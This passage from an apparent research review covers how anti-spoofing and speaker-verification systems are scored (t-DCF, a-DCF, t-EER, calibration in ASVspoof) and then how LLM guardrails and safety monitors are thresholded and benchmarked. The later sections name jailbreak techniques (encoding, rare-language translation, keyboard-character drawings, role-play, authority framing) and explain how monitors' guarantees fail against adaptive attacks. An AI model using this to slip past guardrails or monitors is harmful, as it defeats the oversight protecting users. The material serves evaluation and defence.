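Kinnunen and colleagues (2018) tested the new measure, the t-DCF, on the ten best entries from each of the 2015 and 2017 competitions. They ran every detector with the same verifier, at assumed spoof shares of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The t-DCF ranked the entries in a different order from the EER, which was a reason to change the rules.

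Ranking the 2015 entries by t-DCF instead of EER changed their order. System A had the lowest EER, 1.57%, against 2.55% for system B. By t-DCF, B was the best at all three spoof shares, and A came fourth at a share of 1%. System J had the worst EER of the ten, 7.83%, but ranked sixth by t-DCF at that share.

The 2017 entries, which had to detect replayed recordings, moved further. The table shows four of them with their costs before normalisation.

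| 2017 entry | EER | t-DCF, 1% spoofs | t-DCF, 5% spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 0.1016 | 0.4169 |
| S01 | 6.92% | 0.0646 | 0.1126 |
| S02 | 12.41% | 0.0984 | 0.1847 |
| S06 | 17.96% | 0.0856 | 0.2429 |
| S10 | 21.17% | 0.0914 | 0.2554 |
| Perfect detector | 0% | 0.0227 | 0.0217 |

S01 was the best by every measure. S02 had the second-lowest EER but ranked ninth at a spoof share of 1%, while S10, which had the highest EER, ranked fourth. At a share of 5%, S02 was again second and S10 last.

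The reason is that the EER describes the detector at a different threshold from the one that minimizes cost. When spoofs are rare, the lowest-cost threshold is a lenient one that rejects very few customers, and a detector is useful only if it can still catch some spoofs there. At the EER threshold, the detector rejects many more customers. Kinnunen and colleagues give S02 as an example of a system that does well at the EER threshold and worse at others. If a bank with 1% spoofs ran S02 at its EER threshold, the cost under the formula would be about 0.15, 50% higher than with no detector.

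The no-detector and perfect-detector rows also show the most a detector could save. At a spoof share of 1%, that maximum was 0.0789 per call, of which S01 saved 47% and S02 saved 4%. At 5%, they saved 77% and 59% of the maximum. The 2018 paper describes all the detectors as a substantial improvement on having none. That is fair at a spoof share of 5%, but at 0.1% S02 reduced the cost only from 0.0307 to 0.0305.

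The 2020 paper repeated the analysis with a newer verifier and added the 2019 entries. Every detector it ranked was again better than no detector, but none reached the floor. Normalised costs were higher at a spoof share of 1% than at 5%, as in the example above. T45, one of the two best entries on the 2019 synthetic speech, had a normalised cost only slightly below 1 when the assumed spoof share was 0.1%.

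The same paper shows how much of a t-DCF can come from the verifier. The best 2019 entry on synthetic speech, T05, had a normalised cost of 0.069, of which the floor made up 0.063. The organisers had set the verifier's threshold at its EER, which is a poor choice for a bank with few impostors. Moving the threshold to minimise the floor on the development data cut T05's cost to 0.037 with the same detector. A competition that fixes the verifier rewards only improvements to the detector, which in this case had less room to reduce the cost.

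### Scoring only the final decision

The t-DCF also restricts what people can build, because it needs separate scores from the detector and the verifier and assumes that a caller has to pass both. Some systems do not work like that. A single neural network can take the enrolled voice and the new recording and produce one score for whether the caller is the account holder speaking live. Other systems merge the two programs' scores, so that a very good voice match can make up for a slightly suspicious recording.

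Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed a cost that applies to all of them, the architecture-agnostic detection cost function. It keeps the three weights and ignores how the system reaches its decisions:

a-DCF = T · (share of targets rejected) + N · (share of nontargets accepted) + F · (share of spoofs accepted)

The evaluator runs all three kinds of trial through the complete system and counts the results. This avoids multiplying the programs' error rates together, so their errors need not be independent. The system's final decisions are enough to compute its cost at its current settings. If the system also gives each trial a single score, the evaluator can vary the threshold to find the lowest cost.

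The formula is a special case of a more general one that assigns a separate penalty to each kind of confusion between classes. Shim and colleagues set the penalty for confusing a casual impostor with a spoof to zero, because the system rejects both.

Wang and colleagues normalise the a-DCF for ASVspoof 5 by dividing it by N + F, the cost of accepting every caller. This gives

a-DCF = α · (share of targets rejected) + (1 − γ) · (share of nontargets accepted) + γ · (share of spoofs accepted)

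with α = T / (N + F) ≈ 1.58 and γ = F / (N + F) ≈ 0.84. A system that lets everyone in scores 1, and a system that lets nobody in scores 1.58. Casual impostors account for only 16% of the weight on false acceptances, because the organisers assume that they are five times rarer than spoofs.

The a-DCF has a different divisor from the t-DCF with a fixed verifier, so the two numbers measure different things. In the example of the two banks, the first bank's verifier accepts 40% of spoofs and its whole system has an a-DCF of 0.15, while the second bank's verifier accepts 2% and its whole system has an a-DCF of 0.12. To a customer or a shareholder, the second bank has the better system. But removing the detector would raise the first bank's a-DCF to 0.42 and lower the second's to 0.10. Because the a-DCF measures the security and convenience of the whole system, finding out whether the detector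 contributes anything requires another test without it.

Before the a-DCF, researchers who built combined systems mostly reported a pooled EER, which puts casual impostors and spoofs into one class of callers to reject. Shim and colleagues object that this result depends on the mixture in the test data, and they "strongly discourage any further use" of the pooled EER. Suppose a system accepts 2% of casual impostors and 20% of spoofs at some threshold. If 90% of the impostors in the test are casual, the pooled false acceptance rate is 3.8%. If 90% are spoofs, it is 18.2%. Going by the trial counts in the 2020 paper, spoofs made up 37% of the impostor trials for the 2017 competition and 66% of those for the synthetic speech of 2019. The pooled EER weights the two kinds of attack by these proportions, although nobody chose them as weights.

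### An equal error rate for two programs

Some researchers would prefer a joint measure that needs no priors or costs. *t-EER* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) provides one for systems in which a detector and a verifier work in sequence.

A single program reaches its EER at one threshold. Two programs have two thresholds, and many pairs of settings balance the system's errors. A strict detector with a lenient verifier might do it, and so might the reverse. Each pair gives a different error rate, and which pairs balance depends on how many of the impostors are spoofs. Kinnunen and colleagues choose the one pair at which all three of the system's error rates coincide:

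R + (1 − R) · r = (1 − R) · a = A · s

The shared value is called the concurrent t-EER. A concurrent t-EER of 4% means that, at some pair of thresholds, the system rejects 4% of customers and admits 4% of casual impostors and 4% of spoofs. The proportions of customers, impostors and spoofs in the test data do not affect it, because each rate is calculated from only one kind of trial.

Like the EER, the t-EER measures error at thresholds that hardly any bank would choose, and a bank can't adjust it to suit its own needs. It also needs separate scores from the two programs, so it can't be applied to a single network. The 2023 paper offers it as a complement to measures that state the priors and costs explicitly, which its authors still generally prefer.

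They also point out that there is little official guidance on testing the two programs together. ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard for spoofing detectors in biometrics, does not specify where in the system the detector goes and excludes the security of the overall system from its scope.

### Results from the ASVspoof 5 joint track

ASVspoof 5 was the first of the series to rank complete systems by a-DCF. Entrants could build their own verifier or use the organisers', and could combine it with a detector in any way. The closed and open conditions were the same as in the detection track. Teams that submitted separate scores for their detector and verifier also received a t-DCF and a t-EER. All costs in the table are minimum costs.

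| Entry | Condition | a-DCF | t-DCF | t-EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | Open | 0.0756 | – | – |
| T39 | Open | 0.1156 | 0.4584 | 4.32% |
| T36 | Open | 0.1203 | 0.4291 | 4.54% |
| T23 | Open | 0.1492 | 0.4075 | 4.63% |
| T45 | Closed | 0.2814 | – | – |
| T24 | Closed | 0.2954 | 0.6175 | 9.58% |
| T47 | Closed | 0.3173 | 0.5261 | 7.49% |
| B04 (baseline, single network) | Closed | 0.5741 | – | – |
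| B03 (baseline, detector and verifier) | Closed | 0.6806 | 0.9295 | 28.78% |
| Reference without a useful detector | – | 0.6869 | – | – |

The last two rows compare B03, which combines the organisers' verifier with AASIST, one of the two baseline detectors, and a reference system that replaces AASIST with a detector that guesses at random. Using AASIST reduced the cost by less than 1%, from 0.6869 to 0.6806. Someone who looked only at AASIST's EER of 29.12% in the detection track would expect it to stop a fair number of fakes.

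The way B03 merges its scores may partly explain this poor result. When the organisers ran the same detector in a plain sequence with their verifier and chose the best threshold, the t-DCF was 0.9295, still only 7% better than with no detector. When 94% of callers are customers, a detector that mistakes so much human speech for fakes has to run at a lenient threshold, where it catches few fakes.

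The best entries made a much larger difference. Multiplying an a-DCF by N + F (0.595) turns it back into a cost per call. For every 10,000 calls, the reference's errors cost the bank as much as locking out about 4,090 customers. The errors of T45's open entry cost as much as locking out 450 customers or letting in 45 impostors.

The three measures give different rankings for the teams that came next. Among the open entries with all three figures, T39 was the best by a-DCF and t-EER. T23 had the lowest t-DCF, but five teams beat it by a-DCF. The verifiers probably explain the difference. For the t-DCF, the organisers paired each team's detector with a verifier of their own, whereas the a-DCF reflects the team's verifier and how the team merged the scores. T23 seems to have had a very good detector but a weaker overall system. In the closed condition, the order of T24 and T47 also depends on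 the measure.

T23's closed entry shows how misleading the separate scores can be. It had a t-EER of 49.34%, close to guessing, but its final decisions had an a-DCF of 0.4513, well ahead of both baselines. Its detector achieved a t-DCF of 0.8279 with the organisers' verifier, so the poor t-EER probably comes from the verifier scores that the team submitted.

B04, a single network, did better than B03, but Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that a single network is the better design. All the top entries combined the scores of separate detectors and verifiers.

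### Joint costs since the competition

Later results fit that pattern. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* compares three single-network designs on ASVspoof 5 and reports that, with conventional components, all three have costs between 0.58 and 0.60. Replacing those components with a large pre-trained speech model reduced the cost of the paper's own design to 0.45.

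*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* describes a compromise that keeps the detector and the verifier as separate programs but trains their final stages together, mainly to minimise the a-DCF itself. This gave an a-DCF of 0.196. Because the a-DCF is used in training, the evaluator's choice of priors and error penalties shapes the system as well as its score.

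*Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* reports the lowest a-DCF among these later results, 0.092, which would have come second in the open condition, behind T45. The system's detector and verifier share one large pre-trained model, which stays unchanged, and each adds a small trained part.

The same design has a joint cost of 0.038 on SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrity recordings and fakes made with 23 synthesisers. The joint cost is especially useful there because the detector's EER is already 0.03%, so almost all the remaining errors come from the voice comparison. When the researchers added a second verifier, which they had trained on a larger set of recordings, the cost fell to 0.035 but the detector's EER stayed the same, so a team that tracked only that EER would have had no reason to try the change.

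A low a-DCF holds only for the data used to measure it. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) reports an a-DCF of 0.0375 on SpoofCeleb for a system trained on SpoofCeleb. Without further training, the same system scored 0.32 on data from a 2022 challenge and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5. The a-DCF corrects how errors are weighed, but the error rates it combines are still measured on particular attacks and recordings.

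This is also true of s, the share of spoofs that the verifier accepts. Kinnunen and colleagues computed C₂ separately for each attack in the 2019 data and found large differences among the synthetic-speech attacks. The replay attacks, which all came from one simulation program, differed much less. A single t-DCF averages over these differences. A bank can't know how well its verifier will resist an attack that nobody has tried on it.

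### Who decides what a mistake costs?

An obvious objection to the t-DCF is that someone has to make up its costs and priors, for example that a false acceptance costs ten times as much as a false rejection, or that 5% of calls are spoofs. Its inventors concede in their 2023 paper that choosing these values can be difficult in practice "or feel arbitrary". The 2018 paper calls its bank a hypothetical example and says that nobody can determine how often spoofing really happens. To count all the spoofs it receives, a bank would have to detect every one, which is the problem the research is trying to solve.

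Kinnunen and colleagues answer that leaving the numbers out does not make a measure neutral, because any single figure that combines several kinds of error has to weight them somehow. An overall error rate weights them by the number of trials of each kind in the data. The trials for the 2015 competition included 4,053 from targets and 80,000 from spoofs, so a plain count of errors would give spoofs about 20 times the weight of targets. They call such proportions a "database prior". It reflects how many recordings the organisers happened to make, whereas the asserted prior describes the calls a system will receive in use.

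Nor can an operator avoid the choice. *Joint Optimization* derives the rule that a system should follow to keep its expected cost as low as possible. With the ASVspoof 5 weights, the system should accept a recording if

0.9405 · P(recording | target) > 0.095 · P(recording | nontarget) + 0.5 · P(recording | spoof)

where P is the probability of such a recording from each kind of caller. The priors and costs appear in the decision itself. A bank that sets its threshold by feel is still trading customers against fraud at some rate, and has just not written the rate down.

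Each prior appears only in a product with a cost, so the five free numbers reduce to the two in the normalised a-DCF, α and γ. People who disagree about how common spoofs are and how much each one costs may still agree about the product. For example, a spoof share of 5% at a cost of 10 gives spoofs the same weight as a share of 1% at a cost of 50.

None of this makes the particular values right, and they greatly affect the score. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* recomputed the minimum a-DCF of one system at several assumed spoof shares. It was about 0.60 at a 5% share and 0.9246 at 0.5%, which is hardly better than letting every caller in. The system produces separate evidence for "target", "nontarget" and "spoof", and merges it using an assumed share of spoofs. Correcting that assumption to 0.5% as well lowered the a-DCF to 0.8564 without retraining.

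The ASVspoof 5 organisers assumed that 5% of calls are spoofed, the highest of the three shares in the 2018 paper. That would be a severe attack on any real bank, and it makes detectors look more valuable than they would be when spoofing is rarer. A spoofing competition has good reason to assume a high share, but the published results give only the final cost for each entry. A bank that expects one spoof in a thousand calls can't work out its own cost from that. It would need the three error rates over a range of thresholds, or the scores themselves.

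## Does a threshold set on known attacks hold on new ones?

A bank has to choose its detector's threshold before it knows which callers will play fakes. The minimum cost doesn't reflect this difficulty, because the evaluator chooses the threshold after the test, using the test's correct labels. The actual cost uses a threshold fixed before the test. It can't be lower than the minimum, and it can be higher than the cost of having no detector.

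Suppose a detector scores human speech around 5 and known fakes around −5, and the bank sets the threshold at 0. Fakes from a new synthesiser then score around 2. A threshold of 3.5 would stop most of them, so the minimum cost stays low, but the threshold of 0 lets nearly all of them through, so the actual cost is high. Calibration loss is the part of the actual cost that a better threshold would avoid. If the new fakes instead scored around 5, like human speech, no threshold would help and both costs would rise. The part of the cost that no threshold can avoid is discrimination loss.

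### Scores with a fixed meaning

A score of 0.7 from one detector may be strong evidence of human speech, and the same score from another may be weak evidence. A log-likelihood ratio has a fixed meaning:

score = log [ P(recording | human speech) / P(recording | fake) ]

A score of 0 means the recording is equally probable from a human or a synthesiser. At 0.69 it is twice as probable from a human, and at −0.69 it is twice as probable from a synthesiser.

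With such scores, the best threshold follows from the priors and costs alone. The detector should accept a recording when the expected cost of accepting it is lower than that of rejecting it, which is when the score exceeds

log [ (C_spoof × π_spoof) / (C_miss × (1 − π_spoof)) ]

This value is the Bayes threshold. With the asserted prior of 5% for fakes and the cost ratio of 10 from ASVspoof 5, the threshold is log(0.5 / 0.95), or −0.64. The detector should accept a recording that is up to 1.9 times as likely under synthetic speech as under human speech. A bank that expects only 1% fakes would use −2.29, without collecting new data.

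The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or C_llr, measures how far scores can be trusted as log-likelihood ratios. A human recording with score s adds log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ), and a fake adds log₂(1 + eˢ). The evaluator averages each class separately, then takes the mean of the two averages. A detector that gives every recording a score of 0 has a C_llr of 1, and lower values are better. Confident mistakes add large amounts, such as 7.2 for a fake with a score of 5. AASIST, the better of the two ASVspoof 5 baselines, had a C_llr of 4.0, so its scores were far from true log-likelihood ratios.

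A detector and a verifier in sequence have two thresholds, and in 2020 Kinnunen and colleagues had no formula for the best pair. The right pair also depends on how well each attack fools the verifier, which nobody knows in advance. Rohdin and colleagues later avoided the problem by merging the two scores into one log-likelihood ratio for the whole system:

score = −log (p_N · e⁻ᵛ + p_S · e⁻ᵈ)

Here v is the verifier's score, d is the detector's, and p_N and p_S are the shares of casual impostors and spoofs among the callers to be rejected, weighted by cost. A very low score from either program lowers the merged score, and the system needs only one threshold. The raw scores need not be good log-likelihood ratios, because a calibration step rescales and shifts both sets together to bring the merged score as close as possible to a true log-likelihood ratio.

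### Thresholds from the 2019 development data

Kinnunen and colleagues tested how well thresholds carry over to new recordings by simulating a bank that buys its verifier and its detector from different developers. Both developers had the same development recordings, priors and costs. The verifier's developer chose the threshold with the lowest cost on human speech and passed on the resulting error rates. The detector's developer used those rates to calculate the t-DCF, the joint cost of the two programs, at every threshold, and chose the threshold where it was lowest. The researchers then ran both programs on the evaluation recordings. For comparison, they left the verifier unchanged and gave the detector the best threshold for those recordings.

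| 2019 entry | Attacks | Cost at the best threshold | Cost at the development threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| T05 | Synthetic and converted speech | 0.0367 | 0.3260 |
| T45 | Synthetic and converted speech | 0.0785 | 0.4989 |
| T28 | Replay | 0.0715 | 0.0718 |
| T45 | Replay | 0.0740 | 0.0769 |

On synthetic speech, the cost of T05 rose almost ninefold. The verifier's errors accounted for 0.0304 in both columns, so the detector's contribution rose from about 0.006 to 0.296. Both detectors still helped, since the cost without one would be 1, but T05 now removed 67% of that cost instead of 96%, and T45 removed 50% instead of 92%.

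Replay attacks hardly changed the cost. Kinnunen and colleagues suggest tentatively that this is because the replay attacks, which all came from one simulation program, were much more alike than the synthetic ones. It is probably also because the detectors had already trained on the synthetic attacks in the development data, whereas most of those in the evaluation data were new. A detector tends to score familiar fakes far below human speech. Any threshold in that gap works about equally well on the development data, so the developer cannot tell which one will also stop unfamiliar fakes with higher scores.

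A threshold can also work less well on new speakers and recordings, even without new attacks. When Kinnunen and colleagues set the verifier's threshold at its equal error rate (EER) on the development data instead of the evaluation data, the cost of its errors on human speech rose from 0.0627 to 0.0860 in the synthetic-speech task. That figure excludes fakes, so the increase must come from differences in speakers and recordings. It is much smaller than the increase for the detectors. The experiment covered only two detectors for each type of attack, and the published costs do not separate accepted fakes from rejected customers.

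### Actual costs in ASVspoof 5

Wang and colleagues ranked the ASVspoof 5 detectors by minimum cost but also published their actual costs at the Bayes threshold of −0.64. The table gives the three best entries in each condition. The 2024 team numbers are unrelated to those from 2019.

| Entry | Condition | Minimum cost | Actual cost | C_llr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T32 | Closed | 0.2436 | 0.9956 | 0.95 |
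| T47 | Closed | 0.2660 | 0.3380 | 0.61 |
| T24 | Closed | 0.2975 | 0.2976 | 0.42 |
| T45 | Open | 0.0750 | 1.0000 | 0.79 |
| T36 | Open | 0.0936 | 1.0000 | 0.89 |
| T27 | Open | 0.0937 | 0.1375 | 0.19 |

At the prescribed threshold of −0.64, T45, the best detector in the competition, accepted every recording, including every fake, which gave it a cost of 1. Wang and colleagues explain that the top teams had scaled their scores to lie between 0 and 1. All such scores are above the threshold. If the entries had been ranked by actual cost, T32 would have fallen from first to 20th of the 33 entries in the closed condition, behind both baselines, and T24 would have won. In the open condition, T27 would have won, although T36 had almost the same minimum cost.

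These figures are weaker evidence about new attacks than the 2019 results, although they look worse. T45 would have accepted every known fake as well. Its scores were on the wrong scale, and a team can correct this without changing the order of the scores or the minimum cost. The organisers encouraged log-likelihood ratios but did not require them, and the ranking did not reward them.

One component of the Brno team's open entry had a minimum cost of 0.0848 and an actual cost of 0.1097 on the development set. Rohdin and colleagues rescaled its scores and averaged them with those of two other detectors. This lowered the minimum cost to 0.0693, which would improve the ranking, but raised the actual cost to 1.

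T24 is better evidence on new attacks. Its minimum and actual costs differ by only 0.0001, so a threshold fixed by formula was close to the best possible one for a test set with sixteen attacks, hundreds of speakers and several kinds of compression absent from its training data. This is true of the evaluation set as a whole, but the threshold may have been too lenient for some attacks and too strict for others.

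Good calibration also cannot make up for poor discrimination. On the development set, the right threshold would have cut the actual cost of the Brno team's closed entry by 80%, from 0.6720 to the minimum cost of 0.1374. On the evaluation set, the right threshold would have cut it by only 32%, from 0.8537 to 0.5809, because the detector could no longer tell many of the new fakes from human speech.

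### Guardrail thresholds on other harmless text

People who run guardrails often have no threshold to adjust. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) points out that many guardrails return only a yes-or-no flag or a coarse severity level. An operator who builds a guardrail from a general-purpose model may face the same limit, because Anthropic's API for Claude does not provide the probabilities behind an answer, and neither do OpenAI's reasoning models. Some developers add a third label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", but as *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) notes, the operator must then decide what to do with prompts that receive it.

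Published error rates for a guardrail with no adjustable threshold are at least actual error rates, since nobody could choose the threshold after seeing the correct answers for the test. But an operator who expects few attacks can't make the guardrail more lenient.

Where a threshold is available, an operator can set it by limiting false rejections on a sample of harmless text, as Anthropic did for its classifiers. Alotaibi and Ahmed checked whether the limit holds on other harmless text in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026). They set several detectors to block about 1% of 805 general instructions and placed them around Vicuna-7B, an openly available language model. Two of the detectors were probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, one at a middle layer and the other at an early layer.

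| Harmless text | Blocked by the middle-layer probe | Blocked by the early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions used to set the threshold | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 100 prompts from JailbreakBench | 26% | 7% |
| 400 prompts from OR-Bench | 15% | 1% |

The two test sets are harder than everyday traffic. JailbreakBench pairs each harmless prompt with a harmful one on a similar subject, and OR-Bench tests for excessive refusal. This probe would probably not block a quarter of users' requests to an ordinary chatbot. Still, the promised 1% applied only to text like the 805 instructions.

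Another measurement by Alotaibi and Ahmed suggests why. They tested how well each probe's score distinguished two collections of harmless text. The area under the ROC curve should be about 0.5 if the score reflects only harm, but it was 0.79 for the middle-layer probe and 0.87 for the early-layer probe. The scores therefore depended partly on where the text came from, and changing the source moved them relative to the threshold. Two simpler filters that look only at the prompt's wording blocked none of the 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts, but one of them also blocked no attacks in the main tests.

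### Guardrail scores as probabilities

If a guardrail's score were a reliable probability of harm, an operator could calculate the threshold from priors and how bad each kind of error is, as with a log-likelihood ratio. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail built to produce such a probability. It estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful from the first few words, or parts of words, that a model is about to produce, including alternatives to which the model assigned high probability. To get target values for training, the researchers had the model finish each answer in 16 different ways and used a classifier to count the harmful ones.

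The study measured calibration in two ways. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the observed share of harmful endings. The expected calibration error sorts the predictions into ten bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and averages the gap between prediction and observation across the bands, weighted by the number of predictions in each. On one set of prompts for the model Qwen3-8B, the expected calibration error was 2.5 percentage points for ProbGuard and between 15 and 62 points for six existing guardrails.

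The comparison gives ProbGuard an advantage. Developers train most guardrails to judge finished text, but the guardrails here had to forecast an answer from its opening. ProbGuard's training prompts also came from the same three collections as the test prompts, so these figures do not measure its calibration on unfamiliar material.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues set every guardrail's threshold on one of the three collections, then tried six jailbreak methods on harmful requests from two other sources. With ProbGuard, the average attack success rate was below 1% on both sources, compared with 54% and 38% for the unprotected model. The threshold for Qwen3Guard-stream, a guardrail that also checks answers as the model writes them, worked much less consistently across attack methods. On requests from one source, 4% of PAIR attacks and 40% of AdvPrefix attacks succeeded, although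 the two methods were about equally successful against the unprotected model.

ProbGuard's threshold seems to hold on new attacks, but Huang and colleagues report only attack success rates for this experiment. A guardrail that blocked every answer would bring that rate to 0%, so judging the threshold also requires its false rejection rate on harmless prompts.

### What statistical guarantees cover

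Other researchers in 2026 have tried to give operators a guaranteed limit on errors. Jawad and colleagues do so for guardrails that return only a label. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for deciding what to block, so they choose among instructions instead of thresholds. In the simpler of their two procedures:

1. A program writes 20 candidate sets of instructions.
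2. The researchers try each candidate on labelled attacks that the program has not seen, and count the misses.
3. From that count they calculate an upper confidence limit on the candidate's true miss rate, with an allowance for having tried 20 candidates.
4. They discard every candidate whose limit exceeds a chosen maximum, and keep the remaining one that passes the most harmless inputs.

The true miss rate is then below the maximum with a probability of at least 90%. Strict maximums require a lot of data. By their formula, even a candidate threshold that misses no attacks must be tested on at least 51 to qualify for a maximum of 10%, and on at least 528 for 1%.

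Jawad and colleagues tested maximums of 10%, 20% and 30% on two collections of prompt injections, attacks that insert instructions into a model's input. Every guardrail that qualified stayed within its maximum on the test data, but in four of the twelve settings none of the 20 candidates qualified. A second procedure, which repeatedly rewrites the guardrail's instructions in response to its errors, found a qualifying guardrail in all twelve settings. However, one of those guardrails, chosen at the 10% maximum, blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

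The test attacks were drawn at random from the same collections as the calibration attacks, and the guarantee requires this similarity. Jawad and colleagues state that a different mix of attacks, different users or a different judging model can invalidate the guarantee, and that it does not cover attackers who adapt. Suppose 90% of the calibration attacks belong to a family that the guardrail misses 2% of the time, and 10% to a family that it misses half the time. The overall miss rate is 6.8%, below a maximum of 10%, but it rises to 50% if attackers use only the second family.

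*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets an ordinary score threshold in a similar way, mainly to limit false alarms. Its monitor raises an alarm as soon as a conversation's safety score drops below the threshold. One version keeps the false alarm rate under a chosen limit on average over possible calibration sets. To keep the rate under 5% with 99 safe conversations for calibration, the operator can choose the strictest threshold that flags no more than four of them. A more cautious version keeps the rate under the limit with a stated probability, but usually needs more data.

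The limits held in tests on harmful conversations, but limiting false alarms does not ensure that the monitor catches many harmful answers. It caught nearly all of them in a collection that its scoring model was specially trained for, but less than 80% in a different collection, where Llama Guard supplied the scores.

Schirmer and colleagues also offer a version that limits missed detections. Both versions assume that calibration and deployment data are exchangeable, meaning that a new conversation could just as well have been one of those in the calibration set. For the limit on false alarms, this has to be true only of safe conversations. An operator can roughly meet that condition by calibrating on samples of its own traffic and recalibrating as the traffic changes, which is safer than using a public collection of harmless prompts. For the limit on missed detections, the assumption has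 to be true of harmful conversations. Attackers decide what those look like, so the guarantee doesn't cover a jailbreak method invented after calibration.

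## What do today's guardrail tests measure?

The safety of a guarded model depends on more than the guardrail's threshold, because the model may refuse what the guardrail lets through. Most published tests examine either the model or the guardrail alone. Researchers attack a language model that has no guardrail, or run a guardrail on a list of prompts with no model behind it. Less often, they attack a guarded model and count the harmful answers that reach the user. The three kinds of results are easy to confuse because papers report all of them as a percentage of attacks.

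### The model alone

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two widely cited test suites from 2024, test the model alone. Each supplies harmful requests (JailbreakBench has 100). Researchers rewrite these with a jailbreak method, send them to the model, and measure the attack success rate.

Researchers sometimes reuse these suites to score guardrails. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) object in *BELLS-O* that the prompts usually come from programs that keep rewriting a prompt until it works on one particular model. A guardrail's score on these prompts depends partly on which model the program attacked. They wanted a test designed for guardrails and not tied to any particular model.

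### The guardrail alone

BELLS-O covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Some are specialised classifiers, such as Llama Guard 4. Others are general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers ask whether a text is harmful. BELLS-O reports the detection rate, false rejection rate, delay and price separately.

The project continues *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024), which proposed testing guardrails on recordings of everything that goes into and comes out of the models in an application. The planned tests covered known failures, failures that guardrail developers had not seen, and new kinds of application such as agents. Independent organisations could keep some of the unseen failures private, much as the ASVspoof organisers did with their evaluation attacks. The 2024 project built only one test, for agents, from 200 recordings of a model playing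 text adventure games. In half of them, the model was told to behave as unethically as it could.

For the jailbreak test in BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues started with 720 plain requests, 620 harmful and 100 harmless. They rewrote these using 13 techniques, which gave 6,406 prompts. Some techniques disguise the words, for example by encoding them, translating them into a language with few speakers online or drawing the letters with keyboard characters. Others put the request into a role-play or an order from someone in authority, or hide it in a list of innocent questions. The harmless requests were rewritten in the same way, so the test can distinguish a guardrail that recognises harmful requests from one that only recognises jailbreak techniques.

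Nineteen of the systems took the jailbreak tests. The table gives some of their average results on this collection and three others.

| System | Type | Jailbreaks detected | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose | 77.7% | 14.4% |
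| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General-purpose | 76.6% | 25.6% |
| Ministral 3B | General-purpose | 74.4% | 29.3% |
| Ministral 14B | General-purpose | 68.3% | 9.7% |

Lakera Guard caught the most jailbreaks, but it also blocked four in five of the harmless prompts. All five specialised jailbreak detectors blocked more than a quarter of them. Waibl and colleagues conclude that these detectors react to the form of a jailbreak rather than the harmful request inside it. Newer or larger general-purpose models mostly blocked fewer harmless prompts than older or smaller versions, but rarely caught more attacks.

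These false rejection rates would be much lower on ordinary traffic, because few harmless requests are written as jailbreaks. On plain requests, the specialised guardrail Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B detected 94.9% of the harmful ones and blocked none of the 300 harmless ones. It took 0.19 seconds per prompt and cost about 13 cents per thousand prompts. The general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b detected 94% of the harmful requests and blocked 0.3% of the harmless ones. It cost half as much but took nearly four times as long.

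The researchers also found an irrelevant clue in their own data, like those the ASVspoof organisers tried to remove from theirs. In the first run on plain requests, a small model from the company Mistral had a detection rate of about 97%, far above the other systems. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts, and that model's style apparently helped the small model detect them. After another model paraphrased those prompts, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' rates hardly changed.

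### Should the test leave out the model?

Waibl and colleagues test guardrails without a model because, they argue, a guardrail should block anything that could be dangerous, without having to predict which jailbreaks will work. They therefore never check whether the prompts in their collection get a harmful answer from any model. They also leave out prompts that a program has optimised against a particular model.

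There are also practical reasons to test a guardrail without a model. A company that buys a guardrail may change the language model behind it several times a year, and a jailbreak that fails on the current model may work on the next one. Testing the guardrail alone gives one result that every buyer can use, and it doesn't require a judge to grade the model's responses.

The argument from principle shows how to label the prompts, but not how much each mistake matters. Blocking a jailbreak that would have failed is still correct. But every guardrail misses some attacks, and a buyer choosing between two guardrails needs to know which one's misses lead to harm. Speech researchers likewise stopped relying on the detector's error rate alone because the verifier would have rejected some of the fakes anyway.

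BELLS-O doesn't show a buyer whether the attacks a guardrail misses would work on the model it protects. Of the 13 techniques in the test, drawing letters out of keyboard characters was the hardest to detect, and 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half of these prompts. This gap is serious if the protected model can read such drawings, but harmless if it can't, because the model then can't carry out the request.

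Dorn and colleagues warned that their results were not an absolute assessment of whether an application is safe. A guardrail test can compare guardrails and expose the attack techniques they miss. Researchers also need to run the model to measure how often users would get harmful answers.

A test can run the protected model and still not measure whether attacks succeed. Chang and colleagues placed GuardrailAgent around three language models and had it check both prompts and answers. In their "overall" detection rate, an attack counts as caught if the guardrail flags either one. The rate was 93.9% for attacks on the model ChatGLM3-6B, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. The other 6.1% of attacks passed both checks and count as misses, even though the model may have refused some of them. Chang and colleagues chose models with weak safety training to make the guardrail's contribution clearer.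 With such models, most attacks that get past the guardrail probably do succeed. The same guardrail might add much less to a model that refuses most jailbreaks.

### Filters and model together

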